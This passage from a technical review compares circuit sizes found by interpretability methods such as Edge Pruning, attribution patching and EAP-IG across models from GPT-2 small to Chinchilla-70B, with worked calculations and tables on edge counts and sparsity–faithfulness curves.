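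The overlap between the CodeLlama circuits is 0.35 by the measure used for the 12 GPT-2 runs. The maximum possible overlap was 0.71, because one circuit is larger than the other. Circuits from the GPT-2 runs overlapped by only 0.5 to 0.7 even with an identical task and prompt format, so some of the mismatch in CodeLlama may come from the random starting point. Repeating the CodeLlama search with the same prompt would show how much, but Bhaskar and colleagues report repeated runs only for GPT-2.

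Bhaskar and colleagues also tested each circuit on the other type of prompt. The few-shot circuit scored 75.75% on instruction prompts, only 3.5 points below the instruction circuit. On few-shot prompts, the instruction circuit scored 74.5%, compared with 87.25% for the few-shot circuit. They conclude that a common mechanism explains much of the performance with both prompts, and that further components are needed for the rest.

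The accuracy scores support this less strongly than they appear to, because a shortcut can do well on this task. Suppose that the two halves of an expression are independent and each is true half the time. The whole expression is then true 75% of the time if they are joined by "or" and 25% of the time if they are joined by "and". Guessing from the main operator alone, true for "or" and false for "and", would be right 75% of the time. The shortcut may do less well on the actual test expressions, but scores of 68% to 76% do not establish that the common edges evaluate the whole expression.

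The table also shows that cutting the instruction circuit from 1,041 edges to the 653 common ones lowers its exact match from 90% to 79.75%. A search for a circuit of that size might find a better one, since nobody optimised the common edges as a circuit in their own right.

### Comparing the two models

The 1,041-edge CodeLlama circuit has 2.7 times as many edges as GPT-2's 390-edge circuit, but its share of the model's total edges is about 45 times smaller (0.027% versus 1.2%). If circuit edges grow as a power of total model edges, these figures imply an exponent of 0.21, which is much closer to 0 (a constant edge count) than to 1 (a constant fraction). CodeLlama's few-shot circuit has 3.8 times as many edges as GPT-2's, which gives an exponent of 0.28.

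The exponent is meaningful only if the two circuits do the same task equally faithfully, but their tasks and faithfulness measures differ. The GPT-2 circuit has to pick out a name, while the CodeLlama circuit has to choose between two truth values. Bhaskar and colleagues matched the GPT-2 circuit to ACDC's circuit on KL divergence and logit difference, but they judged the CodeLlama circuit by accuracy and exact match, which depend only on the top answer. Evaluating nested logic may also take more steps than finding a name, in which case some of the extra edges come from the task and not from the model's size.

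The GPT-2 starting point is just as uncertain. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran Edge Pruning on the indirect-object task as a baseline for their own method. They removed 94.77% of the edges, leaving a circuit of about 1,700 edges with a KL divergence of 0.17. The table compares CodeLlama's 1,041-edge circuit with this one and five other GPT-2 small circuits for indirect object identification.

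| GPT-2 small circuit | Edges | CodeLlama's edge count relative to it | Fall in edge fraction | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning with task loss, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* | 320 | 3.3 times | 37-fold | 0.25 |
| Edge Pruning matched to ACDC, Bhaskar and colleagues | 390 | 2.7 times | 45-fold | 0.21 |
| Edge Pruning with KL loss, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* | 499 | 2.1 times | 57-fold | 0.15 |
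| ACDC, Bhaskar and colleagues | 1,040 | 1.0 times | 119-fold | 0.00 |
| Edge Pruning in the timing test, Bhaskar and colleagues | 1,105 | 0.94 times | 126-fold | −0.01 |
| Edge Pruning, Haider and colleagues | 1,700 | 0.61 times | 195-fold | −0.10 |

ACDC's GPT-2 circuit has almost exactly as many edges as the CodeLlama circuit, so that comparison alone would suggest that a model more than a hundred times larger needs no more edges. The apparent effect of model size therefore disappears when ACDC replaces Edge Pruning on GPT-2. Using Edge Pruning on both models does not solve the problem, because its GPT-2 circuits range from 320 to 1,700 edges. In the last two rows, where the GPT-2 circuits follow the model's output more closely, the larger model has the smaller circuit.

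Other choices produce even wider gaps. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran ACDC on the indirect-object task with a single threshold and two ways of replacing the removed edges. The circuits averaged 353 edges with corrupted activations and 2,195 with zeros. The paper also found a three-edge circuit that picks the right name on 86.7% of prompts. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of one late attention head, then to the output. If 87% accuracy were the only requirement, the edge count would rise almost 350-fold from GPT-2 small to CodeLlama.

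*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that learned masks gave much smaller node-level circuits than methods based on attribution scores, at every level of task loss. So if a mask-based circuit in one model differs in size from a score-based circuit in another, part of the difference comes from the method.

The CodeLlama count may leave out embedding edges. With them, the instruction circuit would have 5,882 edges, 15 times GPT-2's 390, and the exponent would be 0.57.

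The lower edge fraction is much harder to explain away. At GPT-2's 1.2%, the CodeLlama circuit would have had about 46,500 edges, but Bhaskar and colleagues nearly matched the model's accuracy with 1,041. Even with the embedding edges included, the fraction would fall about eightfold from GPT-2 to CodeLlama. This is good evidence that at least one task in a large model needs only a tiny share of the model's edges. It is still unclear whether that task needs more edges than a comparable task in a small model.

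A more direct test would be to run Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B with the indirect-object prompts, which would keep the task the same. Finding circuits of several sizes would also let readers compare the two models at equal KL divergence. Bhaskar and colleagues report only one sparsity level per prompt type for CodeLlama, so readers cannot tell whether 500 edges would have done almost as well or 3,000 much better.

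### Later work with learned masks

No published study appears to have repeated the CodeLlama result or extended it to another model with at least 7 billion parameters. It is hard to be certain because applied work also uses learned edge masks, as in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026). But in their 2026 review of discovery methods, Bayat Makou and colleagues still used CodeLlama-13B as their example of how far edge pruning scales.

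Memory is the main obstacle to learning edge masks on large models. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues ran uniform gradient sampling, which learns such masks, on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. They left out Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B because the method needs too much memory as models grow. Where they could run it, it was competitive with the best attribution methods at matching the full model's behaviour, so the missing results for the larger models leave a gap in the evidence.

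Running a fast approximate method before Edge Pruning, as Bhaskar and colleagues suggested, can save memory by narrowing the search. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) tried this on indirect object identification. It discards edges with low attribution scores, then applies Edge Pruning to the rest. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) extends learned masks to models that process sound, masking both edges and individual weights.

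In the nearest extension to a large language model, Haider and colleagues learn masks for nodes (attention heads, MLP blocks and single neurons), again by mixing clean and corrupted activations. Because this method needs no list of earlier outputs, it used 6.3 gigabytes of memory on GPT-2 small, compared with 33.4 for Edge Pruning, and it ran on Llama-3.1-8B using one 40-gigabyte processor. Haider and colleagues did not run the edge-based methods on the Llama models because of the computing resources required.

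Node masks show which components a circuit keeps but not which of them exchange information. The circuit would have the maximum number of edges if every remaining component read from every earlier remaining one. Haider and colleagues make this assumption to estimate edge sparsity in GPT-2 small. The table applies it, with the standard edge-counting rules, to the components they list for indirect object identification in four models.

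| Model | Heads in the model | Heads kept | Share of heads kept | Ceiling on edges | Ceiling as a share of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 34 | 23.6% | 1,964 | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 58 | 11.3% | 6,174 | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 92 | 9.0% | 17,523 | 1.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 260 | 21.7% | 117,625 | 5.3% |

The number of heads in the circuit rises from GPT-2 small to the two Llama models, while their share of the model's heads falls. Bhaskar and colleagues' edge counts follow the same pattern. Haider and colleagues suggest that larger models contain more redundancy and do not need denser circuits for a given task. The shares in the Llama models fit this suggestion, but the circuit in the 8-billion-parameter model still has nearly three times as many heads to explain as the one in GPT-2 small.

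GPT-2 XL does not fit the pattern. It has far fewer parameters than Llama-3.1-8B, but its circuit contains almost three times as many heads, and nearly the same share of the model's heads as in GPT-2 small. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, the ceiling on circuit edges grows about 60-fold while the graph grows 69-fold, so the ceiling scales as graph size to the power 0.97. From GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent is 0.56. On the gendered-pronoun task, the circuit grows only from 32 heads in GPT-2 small to 64 in GPT-2 XL, so growth depends strongly on the task even within one model family.

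These exponents describe upper bounds on edge counts, and the real counts could grow more slowly. When Haider and colleagues pruned edges within a GPT-2 small circuit they had already found with node masks, the share of edges left fell from 6.6% to 2.9%, or from about 2,140 to 940. A large model could have more or fewer removable edges among its remaining components. Haider and colleagues also chose the strength of the sparsity penalty separately for each model and task, so the circuits are not equally faithful. On indirect object identification, the KL divergence was 0.47 in GPT-2 small and 0.56 in GPT-2 XL.

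## Attribution patching and component counts in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters

Edge Pruning needs thousands of gradient steps to find one circuit. Attribution patching scores every component or edge from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes gradients. It has become a standard first step in circuit searches, but its scores are estimates and some are badly wrong. Studies of Llama-7B and Chinchilla-70B used slower methods and counted components instead of edges, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with the 0.03% of edges reported for CodeLlama-13B.

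### Estimating every patch at once

Activation patching takes one forward pass for each location it tests. Pythia-12B has 36 layers with 40 attention heads each. If the query, key, value and output of each head count as separate locations at every token, testing them all on one pair of 15-token prompts takes 86,400 forward passes.

Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut in 2022. Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and M the metric, such as a logit difference. The true effect of the patch is M(a′) − M(a), and attribution patching estimates it as

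M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. In other words, it multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of the metric. One forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations of all components, and one backward pass supplies all the slopes.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to edges, which gives edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of the edge from component u to component v is

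(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where z_u and z′_u are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs and ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. Since v's input is the sum of what all its senders wrote, one gradient serves every edge into v. The number of passes through the model therefore stays the same however many edges there are. The multiplications that combine senders with receivers still grow with the square of the number of nodes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that in Pythia-2.8B these already cost more than computing the activation changes and gradients themselves.

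The scores only rank the edges, so the researcher has to choose how many to keep. The simplest rule is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits with a greedy search, then removed any component left without an incoming or outgoing edge.

Syed and colleagues found that edge attribution patching (EAP) recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods did, on average across their tasks. However, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP circuits could contain most of the expected components and still be unfaithful, meaning that they reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. In Bhaskar and colleagues' timing test, EAP was by far the fastest method, but its circuit was by far the least faithful.

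### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the clean and the corrupted activation. Attention often violates this assumption. When only one key changes, the share of attention that a head gives to that token is σ(x), where x is the token's attention score relative to the others and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve is almost flat once the head gives the token nearly all its attention.

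Suppose a head copies a name to the output, raising the name's logit by 4 times its attention to that name, and the attention is the sigmoid of a score x. On the clean prompt x is 6 and the attention is 0.9975. On the corrupted prompt x is −2 and the attention is 0.1192. Patching in the corrupted score lowers the logit by 4 × (0.9975 − 0.1192) = 3.51. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in x, which is 8, by the logit's slope at x = 6, which is 4 × 0.9975 × 0.00247 ≈ 0.0099, and so predicts a fall of about 0.08. This estimate is about 45 times too small, and it would rank the head below one with an accurately estimated effect of 0.1.

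Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and true rankings in Pythia-12B and found many such misses among queries and keys. They also describe failures that occur when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a component might raise the answer's logit by 2.00 directly and lower it by 1.80 through a later layer, for a true total of 0.20. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 11% too large, the estimated total is 0.002, one hundredth of the true value.

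### Integrated gradients and later corrections

Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), takes the gradient at several blends of the two prompts and averages it:

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) · Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k from 1 to m

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of steps. With m = 1 the formula reduces to EAP. With more steps, some of the blends are likely to fall where the curve is steep. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which in theory takes about five times as much compute as EAP.

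EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this because the gradient is not zero at the blended prompts. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. Circuits built from real activation patching scores were sometimes better than both, so some approximation error remained.

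Kramár and colleagues fix the two failures separately. For queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from that point on, which adds the compute of less than two forward passes. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates. In the example above, if the indirect effect runs through a single layer of a 36-layer model, this raises the estimate from 0.002 to about 0.06. The estimate is still below the true 0.20, but the component is now much more likely to rank high enough for a researcher to test it by actual patching.

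*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in attribution patching to how the rest of the network responds when a component's activation changes. The largest term that attribution patching omits is the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The curvature from the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature left errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The paper's method computes the missing term for the whole network with one more backward pass, and it can split a large change into several smaller steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error by up to 82%.

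The table shows each method applied to the saturated head, assuming that blending the prompts moves x in a straight line. In a real network, the path would not be exactly straight.

| Method | Estimated change in the logit |
|---|---|
| Real patch | −3.51 |
| Attribution patching | −0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | −3.11 |
| Exact attention weights, then gradient | −3.51 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | −0.39 |
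| Second-order correction, 5 steps | −3.68 |

Recomputing the attention weights gives the exact answer only because the example has no other nonlinearity. The single-step correction does poorly because even the curvature is tiny so far out on the curve. Zhang and Wang's warning signal is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, and a value near 1 or above marks the estimate as unreliable. In this example it is about 4, so it would still flag the problem.

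Scoring individual edges more accurately does not always yield small circuits, because the effects of edges are not additive. Wu and Barez looked for circuits behind Llama-3.2-1B's answers to individual astronomy questions. EAP-IG circuits needed about 100,000 edges, 25.9% of the graph, to outperform randomly chosen edges, and adding integration steps did not help. Wu and Barez's own method keeps the best of many candidate circuits and uses the finding that a paraphrase of a question can yield a better circuit for that question. It produced the circuits of about 5,000 edges mentioned earlier, which recover about 60% of the model's performance on a question. The tests are not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the 100,000 edges were artifacts of the search method.

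### Components that matter and components that suffice

A component count can mean the number of components that have a measurable effect when a researcher patches each one alone, or the number that are enough to reproduce the behaviour when the rest are corrupted. Neither number determines the other. If two heads back each other up, patching either one alone may change little, yet the circuit needs one of them. A model may also have hundreds of components with small effects that a circuit can do without.

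On the first question, Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used two kinds of node: the query, key, value and output of each head at each token, and single MLP neurons at each token. They ranked the nodes by estimated effect, actually patched them in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find the nodes with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching nodes in random order or in groups. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

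They plot the true effects instead of giving a count, which would depend on how large an effect has to be before it matters. They do offer a way to bound the count. They set aside the top-ranked nodes (1,024 in their examples), patch random subsets of the rest, and use a statistical test to find an upper limit on the effect of any single node they have missed. If that limit is, say, 0.01, then at most 1,024 nodes have an effect above 0.01, at the chosen level of confidence. For a 15-token prompt in Pythia-12B, 1,024 is 1.2% of the attention nodes. The bound doesn't show that those nodes could do the task by themselves.

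### Llama-7B: 72 heads for tracking objects

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) addressed the second question in Llama-7B, an early Llama model from Meta. Each prompt describes seven objects in seven labelled boxes, and the model has to say what one of the boxes contains.

They used path patching, which corrupts one route between two components and measures the drop in the probability of the right answer. They began with the heads that write directly to the output, then repeatedly worked backwards to the heads that feed those already found. This gave four groups of 50, 10, 25 and 5 heads, 90 in total. The method has no natural cut-off, so they then removed heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72.

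To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every other head with its average. The circuit answered 66% of 500 prompts correctly, the same as the full model. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%, and random sets of the same number of heads scored 0%. Because they compared overall accuracy rather than individual answers, the circuit and the model may still disagree on many prompts.

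Llama-7B has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, so the circuit's 72 heads are 7.0% of the model's 1,024. Prakash and colleagues kept all 32 MLP blocks without testing whether the task needs them, because they were interested in how information moves between tokens. With these blocks included, the circuit has 104 of 1,056 components, or 9.8%.

They repeated the search in two versions of the model in which additional training on arithmetic had raised accuracy on the task to 82%. The original 72 heads reached 72% and 73% accuracy in these models. The search found circuits of 175 heads in each, nearly twice the 90 found in Llama-7B before pruning. Since all three models have the same graph, training alone can change a circuit's size by a factor of about two. Someone comparing two models of different sizes could easily mistake such a change for an effect of scale.

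### Chinchilla-70B: 45 components at the last step

The largest model in this group is Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

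Lieberum and colleagues converted each component's output into logits separately to measure how much it directly raises the correct letter's logit relative to the average for the four letters. They averaged this effect over 128 prompts from six topics that Chinchilla handles well. A few components had fairly large effects, and many had small ones. The top 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. They are 32 of the 5,120 heads (0.6%) and 13 of the 80 MLP blocks (16%), or 0.9% of all components.

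As a check, they ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs from a second question. The model then gave the second question's answer with most of its usual accuracy. This test is weaker than the one for Llama-7B because the 45 outputs came from a run in which all 5,200 components worked normally, so they already contained an answer computed by earlier components. In a standard circuit test, the 45 components would have to compute the answer from corrupted inputs.

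Lieberum and colleagues say they found only the final part of the circuit. One head in layer 24 had little direct effect on the output but a large total effect, because it brings information about the correct answer's text to the last token, where later heads use it to find the letter. Those later heads also depend on a diffuse set of MLP blocks in the early and middle layers. Direct effect can also overstate a component's importance. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

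The closest match in Llama-7B is the group of heads that writes directly to the output, which had 50 heads before pruning. Chinchilla has only 32 heads at this stage, although it has five times as many in total, but the tasks and cut-offs differ. Chinchilla models of different sizes could not be compared because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%.

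### Component counts since 2024

More recently, Haider and colleagues identified 92 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 9.0% of the total. This is close to the 7.0% in Llama-7B, although the task and method were different. Other recent work has aimed to make scores faster to compute or more accurate. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces gradients with sparse linear regression on recorded activations. On a benchmark of mostly synthetic circuits, this method matched the accuracy of EAP-IG with a fraction of the computation. The paper's experiments extend to models of up to 9 billion parameters.

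Some studies set the circuit's size in advance instead of measuring it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the heads and MLP blocks of five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and kept a fixed percentage of them for each prompt. Keeping 10% leaves about 23 components in Gemma 2 2B and 119 in Qwen3 4B. The counts differ only because Qwen3 4B has more components.

Their results also raise doubts about what a component count measures. Circuits that EAP-IG and a related method found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, on the same measure as the Edge Pruning runs. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Much of what the method selects is therefore general-purpose components,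 especially MLP blocks, which made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Li and Subramani did not test models of 7 billion parameters or more, but the finding is a reason for caution about the Llama-7B count, which includes all the MLP blocks by assumption.

### Why component fractions look so large

A share p of the components can contain at most about p² of the edges, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. This gives the earlier limit of 1% of the edges for 10% of the components.

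Llama-7B's graph has 1,592,881 edges by the standard formula, since it has the same number of layers and heads as Llama-3-8B. If the 72 heads in its circuit are spread evenly over the layers and every kept component reads from every earlier one, the circuit has about 12,900 edges, or 0.8% of the graph. For Chinchilla's 45 components, the same reasoning gives about 2,600 edges out of 39.7 million, or 0.006%.

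| Model | Components kept | Share of components | Possible edges among them | Share of the graph's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 104 | 9.8% | about 12,900 | 0.8% |
| Chinchilla-70B, last step only | 45 | 0.9% | about 2,600 | 0.006% |
| CodeLlama-13B, instruction circuit | not reported | not reported | 1,041 actually kept | 0.027% |

Chinchilla's 0.9% is more than thirty times CodeLlama's 0.027%, but it is a share of components, not edges. Chinchilla's circuit contains a smaller share of its model's edges than CodeLlama's does, even if all 45 of its components are fully connected.

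Estimating the number of components from the number of edges is even less certain. The 1,041 edges in the CodeLlama circuit could involve only about 26 heads if they connect heads as densely as possible, or about 1,000 of the model's 1,640 components if they form long separate chains. The same fraction of edges could therefore involve anywhere from 2% to about 60% of the components.

The true edge count in Llama-7B may be well below the ceiling. In Prakash and colleagues' account, a group of 5 heads feeds a group of 25, which feeds a group of 10, which feeds a group of 50, which writes to the output. Before pruning, there are at most 125 + 250 + 500 + 50 = 925 such edges, close to CodeLlama's 1,041. But this count leaves out every edge to or from an MLP block. Prakash and colleagues also tested the circuit with all connections among its components in place, so their result shows that 72 heads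 and the MLP blocks are enough for the task, but not how many of the edges between them are needed.

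## How the sparsity–faithfulness curve changes with model size

Most of the circuits described so far have a single reported size, but adding edges to a circuit usually makes it match its model more closely. A sparsity–faithfulness curve shows this trade-off for one model, task and discovery method. The available curves suggest that models with larger graphs need a smaller share of their edges to reach a given faithfulness but, in most cases, more edges in total. This evidence comes from few models, and the ranking of two models can change with the faithfulness level used to compare them.

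### Tracing a curve

With attribution patching, a researcher traces the curve in four steps:

1. Score every edge, for example with EAP-IG, and rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores.
2. Keep the top k edges and corrupt all the others.
3. Run this circuit on the task's prompts and measure its faithfulness.
4. Raise k and repeat until the circuit contains the whole graph.

The scoring happens only once, so each further point on the curve takes little more compute than running the model on the prompts. Learned masks take more because each sparsity needs its own search. For CodeLlama-13B, each extra point would have taken about another 1,120 processor-hours, which may be why that model has one circuit per prompt type and no curve.

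A sparsity–faithfulness curve shows how faithful a circuit of a given size is, and also how large a circuit has to be to reach a given faithfulness. Studies that measure the required size often set the target at 85% faithfulness. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) stop short of 100% because faithfulness rises quickly at first, but reaching 100% requires many additional edges that each matter very little. Raising the target therefore adds more of these edges to the circuit.

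### Why one point cannot rank two models

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, traced sparsity–faithfulness curves for two versions of GPT-2 small. Both started from OpenAI's released weights and were trained further on the same billion tokens of text, one in the ordinary way and the other adversarially. In adversarial training, an automated attack slightly shifts the vectors of the input tokens in the direction that most increases the model's error, and the model learns to predict the text anyway. After training, both versions still chose the right name in more than 99% of indirect-object prompts.

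Both versions have 32,491 edges, so ranking them by edge count or edge fraction gives the same order. The table shows the share of the logit difference recovered at several points on each curve.

| Edges kept | Edge fraction | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
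| 4,000 | 12.3% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a target of 70%, the standard model's circuit has 512 edges and the adversarially trained model's has 1,000. At 80% and 85%, both circuits have 1,000 edges. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needs 1,000. At 95%, they need 16,000 and 2,000. Researchers who reported only one target could therefore conclude that adversarial training makes the circuit larger, smaller or no different in size, depending on the target they chose.

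The large gaps arise because the standard model's curve is nearly flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. Its faithfulness rises by only four points over that range, so raising the target by one or two points can add thousands of edges to the circuit. The adversarially trained model has already passed 0.9 at 1,000 edges.

Elimadi tested sizes that roughly double at each step, and each reported size is the first that reached the target. The sizes that tie at 85% could therefore differ by almost a factor of two. At 95%, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 16.

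Adding edges can also lower faithfulness, because a ranking by absolute score includes edges that push the model away from the right answer. The adversarially trained model reaches 0.97 with 2,000 edges but falls to 0.92 with 4,000. If faithfulness had to stay above 95% at every larger circuit size tested, this model would need 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

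The advantage at 90% and 95% is probably not specific to one training run, because it also appeared in three other adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's robustness checks and in a pair trained on a different text dataset. As with the fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, training changed the circuit's size while the graph stayed the same, but here the size changed several-fold.

#### The same score can mean different things

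Results can also differ between studies at the same circuit size, even when the curves should be nearly the same. Wu and Barez used EAP-IG to build a 1,000-edge circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small that recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance. Elimadi's standard model scored 87% with the same method and number of edges.

The two studies corrupt the prompt differently. Wu and Barez replace the repeated name with a third name, so the corrupted prompt barely favors either candidate. Elimadi swaps the two names, so the corrupted prompt favors the wrong one. If it favors the wrong name as strongly as the original prompt favored the right one, a score of 0% means a full lead for the wrong name and 50% means no preference. On that scale, 87% corresponds to only 74% of the original lead, which would explain more than half of the gap between the studies. The common target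 of 85% would correspond to 70%.

### One task in four models

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) traces sparsity–faithfulness curves for one task in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The task tests whether a model distinguishes living agents from inanimate causes. After "The bridge was inspected by the", the model should favour nouns such as "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", it should favour nouns such as "storm". The metric is the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

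Researchers ranked edges with EAP-IG on 500 prompt pairs per model, then looked for the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness on about 4,000 other pairs. That circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models.

These are percentages of merged edges, meaning that a head's query, key and value inputs count as one. The paper gives the number of merged edges in each circuit. The totals in the table come from the formula for the standard graph, adjusted for this convention, and reproduce the 1.74% for Qwen.

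| Model | Possible merged edges | Merged edges in the circuit | Edge fraction | Faithfulness reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11,611 | 1,342 | 11.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46,326 | 4,992 | 10.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 238,323 | 16,806 | 7.1% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 689,599 | 12,017 | 1.7% | 85.6% |

Qwen's circuit contains the smallest fraction of its model's edges, and GPT-2 small's contains the largest. However, GPT-2 small's circuit has the fewest edges in total, and Qwen's has nine times as many. The difference is still ninefold after splitting the merged edges into separate query, key and value inputs, which gives 3,188 edges for GPT-2 small and 28,099 for Qwen.

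#### When the two measures disagree

This reversal occurs whenever the growth exponent is between 0 and 1. Here the edge counts differ only ninefold, while the graphs differ 59-fold in size.

Two models' curves can switch order at every level of faithfulness when edge counts are divided by graph size. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, this division shifts each curve to the left without changing its shape, and it shifts the curve of the model with the larger graph further. The same measurements can therefore make GPT-2 small look sparser than Qwen along the entire curve when plotted by edge count, and less sparse along the entire curve when plotted by fraction of edges.

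The edge fraction can also differ for reasons largely unrelated to parameter count. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B both have about 4 billion parameters, but Gemma has 8 heads in each of its 34 layers and Qwen has 32 in each of its 36, which gives Qwen about 15 times as many possible edges. Qwen's circuit has 2.4 times as many edges as Gemma's, but its edge fraction is one-sixth as large.

#### How far to trust the four sizes

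The circuits are stable across prompt samples. When Punzo and colleagues repeated the search with three different samples, the overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.8 or more, higher than the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small. Random circuits of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful.

The exact order is less certain. Llama's circuit reached 92%, above the 85% target, because the next smaller size tested fell short. Its count at exactly 85% would be lower and could be close to Qwen's. Punzo and colleagues also tested each model on a different set of prompts, because they kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly, slightly under half of the 9,532 in the shared collection.

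Qwen's circuit may be small partly because it captures less of what the full model does. Punzo and colleagues tested all four circuits on passive sentences from BLiMP, an existing set of grammar tests, with the same target nouns. GPT-2's circuit was right on 95% of these sentences and Llama's on 91%, but Qwen's was right on only 33%, although the full Qwen model was right on 84%. A Qwen circuit that had to work on both kinds of sentence might need considerably more edges, which would narrow the gap in edge fraction.

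The study also measured how few corrupted edges are enough to break the behaviour in the full model. Corrupting the 20 highest-ranked merged edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.06 in every model, while corrupting other sets of 20 high-ranking edges did much less damage. Twenty edges are 0.17% of GPT-2 small's merged graph and 0.003% of Qwen's, so by this measure the edge count hardly changed while the fraction fell 59-fold. But these edges are not enough to perform the task. Many of them, particularly those from the input to the first MLP block, carry information that everything downstream depends on, and a model of any size could have such a bottleneck.

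### Averaged and fixed edge fractions

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle applied the same 85% target to ten language tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. On average across the models, the circuit for subject–verb agreement (continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are") contained 0.71% of the edges, and the circuit for naming the colour of one object in a list contained 3.00%. At the same faithfulness, the choice of task can change the edge fraction at least fourfold.

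An average fraction across models cannot be converted into a single edge count, because the models' graphs differ too much in size. By the standard formula, Gemma-2 2B has 74,218 possible edges and Llama-3 8B has 1,592,881. If each model's circuit had exactly the average fraction, the agreement circuit would have about 530 edges in Gemma and 11,300 in Llama, and the coloured-objects circuit would have about 2,200 and 47,800. Gemma's coloured-objects circuit would then be much smaller than Llama's agreement circuit, even though the coloured-objects task has the higher average fraction.

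All ten tasks share some of these edges. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and the shared edges ran mostly between those blocks, from the first layers to the last. A larger model has more MLP blocks and therefore more possible edges between them, so a circuit's edge count could grow with model size even if its task-specific part did not.

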